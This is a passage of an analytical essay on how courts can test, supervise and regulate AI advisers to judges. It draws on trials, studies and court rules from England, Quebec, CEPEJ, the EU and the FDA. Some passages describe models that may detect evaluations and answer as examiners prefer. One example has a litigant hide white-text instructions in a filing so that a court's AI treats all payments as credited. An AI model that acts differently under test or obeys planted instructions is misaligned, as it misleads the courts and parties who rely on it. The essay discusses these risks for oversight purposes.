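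An online adviser may also change without the court knowing. If the company replaced the model after the 250th case, only the last 50 cases concern the current version, and they support a limit of about 6%. A newer version isn't always better at a particular task. In drafting tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, GPT-5.1 made more citation errors than the best version of GPT-4o. A court should record which version it tested, ask the company to report any changes, and repeat the test after each one.

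If the test is repeated with the same cases, a model might give the right answers from memory. *Judge AI* points out that a model's training data may include published cases and their outcomes. Unpublished files are safer, provided the court does not let the company train on them.

Many legal questions have no agreed answer to test against. If the answer key is what judges decided in the past, an adviser can score well by repeating their mistakes. Testers can avoid part of this problem by changing one fact in a case at a time and checking whether the advice changes. A burglar's sentence should not depend on his name, for example, whatever the right sentence is. Such a test can expose unequal treatment, but it can't show that the recommended sentences are right, because an adviser that recommends ten years for every burglar would pass.

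The adviser may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were designed to do. A language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. This makes good test results less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model behaved better because of the test.

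Artificial cases are probably the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was deciding a pending case at the Yugoslav tribunal, which had closed in 2017. A newer model might detect that the case is artificial and give the answer it predicts an examiner would prefer. This risk is likely to be greater for a question about a defendant's race, where the preferred answer is obvious, than for a bank reconciliation, where the model has to do the same work whether or not it is being tested.

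A court can make tests harder for the adviser to recognise by using its ordinary work. It could pick one in 20 of its real default requests at random, have an experienced clerk decide them without seeing the advice, and compare the clerk's decisions with the advice. With 30,000 requests a year, that would provide 1,500 test cases. The adviser would receive the same material as usual, with nothing to mark the sampled cases. The sample would include new kinds of case as they arrived, and the court would see within weeks if an update had made the adviser much worse. The clerk will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to check the file whenever the clerk and the adviser disagree.

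## Rules and working methods for the person who receives the advice

A clerk who decides a sample of cases without seeing the advice helps the court measure the adviser's performance. Some researchers recommend deciding every case before seeing the advice, because someone who already has a view may be less inclined to accept a wrong answer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people over-rely less on AI advice when they don't see it immediately. They asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates by swapping an ingredient. A simulated AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and people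 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

A later test with experts was less encouraging. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

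Deciding first may therefore make people more stubborn without making them better at spotting errors. Whether this improves team accuracy depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time alone and follows right and wrong advice equally often, and deciding first cuts the share of advice she follows from 80% to 60%. By the earlier formula, team accuracy rises from 63% to 66% if the adviser is right 60% of the time, but falls from 87% to 84% if the adviser is right 90% of the time.

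Deciding before seeing the advice works better for predicting whether defendants will break the terms of their release. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports that in an earlier experiment comparing several ways of presenting a risk estimate, people predicted most accurately when they made their own estimate first. This did not fully protect them from bad advice. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person less accurate.

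The main drawback of deciding first is that a clerk who has to read all 55 pages of a debt file before opening the advice saves no time by having it. The method makes more sense for cases a judge would study closely anyway, or for a single disputed point, such as whether the bank's notice was reasonable.

English judges already use AI in this order to anonymise judgments. According to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), the judge prepares the judgment as usual, then an AI suggests changes to remove identifying details, which the judge can accept or reject. The judge knows the text well and can easily assess each suggestion, but the AI may still overlook a detail that identifies someone.

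If the judge in *Loomis* had written a dated note of their first view before seeing the COMPAS score, an appeal court could also have compared the note with the sentence to test the claim that the score made no difference. Judges might object to preserving their provisional thoughts, and might write less frankly if they expected others to read the note.

### Showing advice only where it is likely to help

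Noti and Chen used a program to decide whether to show the advice. They trained it on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise when an algorithm's risk estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's. In their experiment, 1,096 crowd workers each estimated the risk for 50 real defendants. If the program predicted that the algorithm would do better, the person saw its estimate and could revise their own. Otherwise the person's first estimate was final.

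The score for each prediction was 1 minus the square of the error. Someone who predicted a 30% risk that a defendant would break the terms would score 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the defendant complied and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the defendant did not.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
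| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, so people with selective advice still did slightly worse than the algorithm on this measure. They did slightly better than it on a simpler measure that didn't square the errors.

People took advice more seriously when they saw it less often. They adopted the algorithm's exact figure 74% of the time when the program chose which cases to show it for, and 31% of the time when they always saw it. People also seemed to learn from constant advice to imitate the algorithm, which never estimated a risk of zero. Those who always saw its estimates almost stopped estimating zero themselves, although their zero estimates had been more accurate than their average estimate. People who received selective advice kept giving zero estimates.

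The gain came with more mistakes of one kind. Compared with always showing the advice, the program lowered the share of compliant defendants whom people rated as high risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of violators whom they rated as low risk from 42% to 51%. Whether a court would want the program depends on how it weighs the two errors.

The method is harder to use in court than in an experiment. The program learned from records of defendants whose behaviour after release was known, and most legal questions have no similar record. A judge who received no advice might also take that as agreement, which would be risky because the program chose wrongly about a quarter of the time.

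### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest trial of an AI adviser for judges tested training as well as the tool. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers, and its footnotes link to the passages it retrieved. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges from 118 courts to three groups.

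| Judges | What they received |
|---|---|
| 1,197 | JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it in judicial work |
| 180 | JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law |
| 182 | The general course only |

The lectures warned about invented citations, and the judges practised checking answers against sources. Assignment to this group led judges to log in about 56 times and send 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who took only the general course.

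Training also led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify. A judge can quickly compare an edited paragraph with the one she wrote. A summary is harder to check, because she has to read the original to find out what it left out. The course understated this difficulty when it presented summarising as low-risk.

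Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT with the lectures early in 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the district average of about 29,200.

This estimate is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. The court records cover whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with many trained judges to districts with few, and the number trained depended partly on how many volunteered. The districts were similar beforehand, but there is only one year of results afterwards. The effect also looks very large given how little the judges used JudgeGPT. If the trained judges alone account for the extra resolved cases, each resolved about 32% more than usual while sending JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week.

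The trial also does not show whether the decisions were correct. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but it is too early to know how many appeals will succeed. A language model also compared opinions that each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later one better in 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers' choices matched the model's about as often as they matched each other's, so its ratings probably reflect something that lawyers recognise as quality. But a chatbot can make an opinion clearer and better argued without making the result right. The judges also submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, and may have chosen their best.

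About one prompt in five asked JudgeGPT to do a substantial part of the judge's own work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little input. Most of the judges had been taught to use it responsibly, and its footnotes made at least the citations easy to check. Rules that require judges to verify everything have to work even when judges delegate their own work in this way.

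### Telling the parties

In *Masina*, the judge disclosed her use of ChatGPT when the parties could no longer respond. If she had sent them the table of payments before ruling, the borrower could have pointed out any payment that was missing. The parties know the facts and have a strong interest in finding errors, so they may catch omissions that a careful judge would miss.

When a judge uses AI, the parties need to see the output, the question the AI was asked and a list of the documents it received, because they can't check the advice if they are told only that AI was used. Under the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, parties have the right to know which elements of a ruling AI assisted, and should have equal access to its outputs.

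England's judicial guidance of December 2023, by contrast, stated that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Yet Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, wants a declaration when AI has helped to prepare a witness statement or expert report. The difference has some justification, because courts traditionally keep a judge's deliberations private and the parties can appeal against the published reasons. If judges had to disclose every AI query, lawyers might spend more time arguing about the queries than about the case.

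A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The judge would have to disclose advice that gave her a fact, a calculation or a precedent that the parties had not addressed, but not a correction to her grammar. The parties could then answer the new material as if the other side had raised it.

Disclosure may also help expose manipulation. CEPEJ warns that parties may hide instructions to a court's AI in their documents, for instance as invisible text. Suppose a borrower adds white text to a white page of a filing, telling the AI to treat every payment as credited. The instruction might not appear in the AI's reasons, but the bank would probably notice the strange result if it saw the table. In a default case, where the debtor is absent, disclosure to the parties would reach only the debt buyer.

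### Giving one's own reasons

A court may annul a decision when the decision-maker fails in the duty to write their own reasons. In Quebec, an arbitrator's award relied on court decisions that did not exist and that AI had probably invented. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) reports that these decisions were central to his reasoning. The Superior Court annulled the award and found that he had in effect delegated the drafting of his reasons.

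A duty to give reasons can also push judges towards the advice if it applies only when they reject it, because following the advice is then easier, especially for a busy judge. Under the CEPEJ guidelines, judges don't have to justify departing from an AI's recommendation. This removes that pressure but does not stop a judge who agrees from copying the AI's reasons. It seems better to require judges to give reasons based on the evidence and the law whether or not they follow the advice. Writing these reasons may reveal a weak argument, as when a judge finds that an opinion "won't write". The trials of risk scores and JudgeGPT did not test whether such a duty makes judges better at catching wrong advice.

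### What three sets of court rules demand

The judiciary of England and Wales issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It permits AI to support judicial decisions but, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, not to determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools that protect data, keep it in the UK and have no web access.

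These conditions for tools mainly protect confidential data and do not make the outputs easier to verify. A tool without web access needs its own legal database to find precedents reliably. "Verify" can mean anything from looking up a date to reading a long witness statement in full. Pilots have examined how much human checking the outputs need, and judges would benefit from knowing the results for each task.

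The CEPEJ guidelines ask much more of the adviser. It should give the specific source of each statement, check its legal citations automatically, and warn the judge when it can't verify something against an official database. Its designers should not prioritize making it persuasive. The experiments on quotations and persuasion support these demands fairly well.

The CEPEJ guidelines also call for things that current technology cannot provide, namely that systems reveal their internal inference process and that courts use only interpretable models. Taken literally, the demand for interpretable models would exclude every large language model, although the guidelines are about using them. An official might try to meet the demand to reveal the inference process by having the model write out its reasoning, but the hint tests showed that such reasoning can omit what caused the answer. Requiring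 it may therefore produce more text without helping the judge to check the advice.

In September 2026, Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines that restrict what judges may ask AI. That March, a newspaper had reported that a judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that did not exist. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment includes invented Supreme Court cases, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

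Quebec court guidelines, as described in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text, to do some administrative work, and to locate information in specified sources. Judges may not use it for substantive legal reasoning, for assessing evidence or credibility, or for drafting those parts of a decision. They must independently verify whatever it produces and remain fully responsible for every fact and citation. Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) calls the guidelines recommendations, so they leave judges some discretion.

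| | England and Wales | CEPEJ | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand on the adviser | Approval and data security | Sources, checked citations, an explanation | Secure settings, until the courts have an approved tool |
| Main demand on the judge | Verify and approve every output | Review every output thoroughly | Use it for narrow tasks and verify the results |
| AI in legal reasoning | May support it but not replace it | May help with research and routine drafts, but not new questions of law | Not allowed |

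Under the Quebec rules, the adviser needs to give less justification because most of the permitted outputs are easy to check. A judge who wrote a paragraph can tell whether the AI's version still means the same thing. A file search is harder to check because the AI may miss something.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Tools for purely administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments, are not in this category.

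Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their outputs, and stay alert to over-reliance. These measures are useful, but they don't ensure that overseers can verify a particular piece of advice. For example, a judge may know that a system sometimes misses precedents and be free to ignore its advice, but still be unable to tell whether it has missed one in the current case.

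People affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI system also have a right to an explanation from whoever used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A defendant could learn from it that the judge consulted a system that recommended cash bail, and could contest the judge's reasons, but he would not necessarily find out whether the recommendation would have changed if only the name on the file had been different.

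The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for judicial systems to 2 December 2027.

### Two tests from outside the courtroom

Most of these rules assume that the adviser only recommends and the person who receives the advice decides. A 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union provides a test of that assumption. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a person, and a bank then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the information, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the bank refused a loan almost every time the score was too low.

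The court wanted to close a gap that also troubled the judges in *Loomis*. The bank made the final decision but did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would otherwise have had no duty to explain it. The ruling concerned credit and does not directly govern bail or sentencing, but its reasoning suggests that calling advice non-binding doesn't settle who made the decision.

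To apply this test, a court would have to measure how much the advice changes decisions, because a judge can agree with advice that had no effect on the decision. In Dane County, most of the agreement between the judge and the PSA would have happened even if the judge had not seen the advice. Asking judges to decide a random sample of cases before seeing the advice would show how often it changes their minds.

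In a 2025 ruling on the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, the same court held that a complex formula does not sufficiently explain an automated decision. It suggested that the company might instead show how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For someone refused a loan, this is probably more useful than a list of weights.

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, issued in January 2026, recommends that developers explain the method and the data behind it in plain language, and that the software point out missing or unusual information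 about the patient. Software that advises on urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the clinician has no time to review the advice.

By this standard, the Default Assistant would do well on the date of a payment, where it shows the reviewer the passage. COMPAS would do badly, because the judge cannot see how it weighs the facts. A chatbot's ten-page memo might meet the standard in principle, but not for a judge with ten minutes to read it.

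The 2026 guidance relaxes the 2022 version in one respect. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Someone still has to establish that only one option is appropriate.

The condition also concerns what the software is intended to allow, which may differ from what clinicians do. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, they could see that a biased model was relying on irrelevant features, and it still lowered their accuracy. (Software that analyses medical images, as that model did, cannot use the exemption.)

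Software that fails the test can still be used, but it remains subject to the rules for medical devices, which may require evidence that it is safe and effective. Courts could take a similar approach and require more advance testing when a judge cannot review the basis of the advice. The redraft of Rule 707 similarly lets validation studies make up for a missing explanation.

### Banning AI from legal reasoning

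The case for a ban like Quebec's is strongest where the judge cannot check the AI's advice. If the advice is that a witness is lying or that a burglar deserves a three-year sentence, the judge has no source to look up and no calculation to repeat. The AI's reasons may persuade the judge even if they are wrong, and a ban prevents this by keeping the judge from reading them.

But bans are hard to enforce. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) acknowledges that several judges were already using such tools personally in 2024, without court oversight. A judge who breaks the rules has a reason to hide it, and the parties cannot contest advice they don't know about. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Dmitry Shniger complains that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology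 properly. The training in Pakistan suggests that teaching judges proper use can change what they ask for.

It is also hard to say where legal reasoning begins. The Quebec guidelines forbid any use that has the "effect or purpose" of determining the outcome. A permitted search that misses one of six relevant pages could easily have that effect. England faces the same difficulty. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* says that English guidance warns judges against using AI for legal research, but Scottish Legal News reports that the government plans to test AI assistants that would do legal research for Crown Court judges.

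A ban also deprives judges of good advice. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, GPT-5 followed the law far more often than the federal judges did. A judge who could not consult it on such a question would probably make more mistakes, at least where the law leaves little discretion.

A rule that lets the judge use AI if she verifies its output works for a quotation, but it gives a false sense of security when checking the advice would take as long as doing the work. A better rule would allow AI only where she can confirm the output from something outside its conversation with her. She could then use it to look for precedents, contradictions and missing payments, but not to assess credibility or choose a sentence.

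This would allow one use that the Quebec guidelines appear to forbid. A judge who has finished a draft could ask an AI for precedents that contradict it, then read the ones it names. The search might stop her from getting the law wrong, and a bad suggestion would waste only a few minutes of her time.
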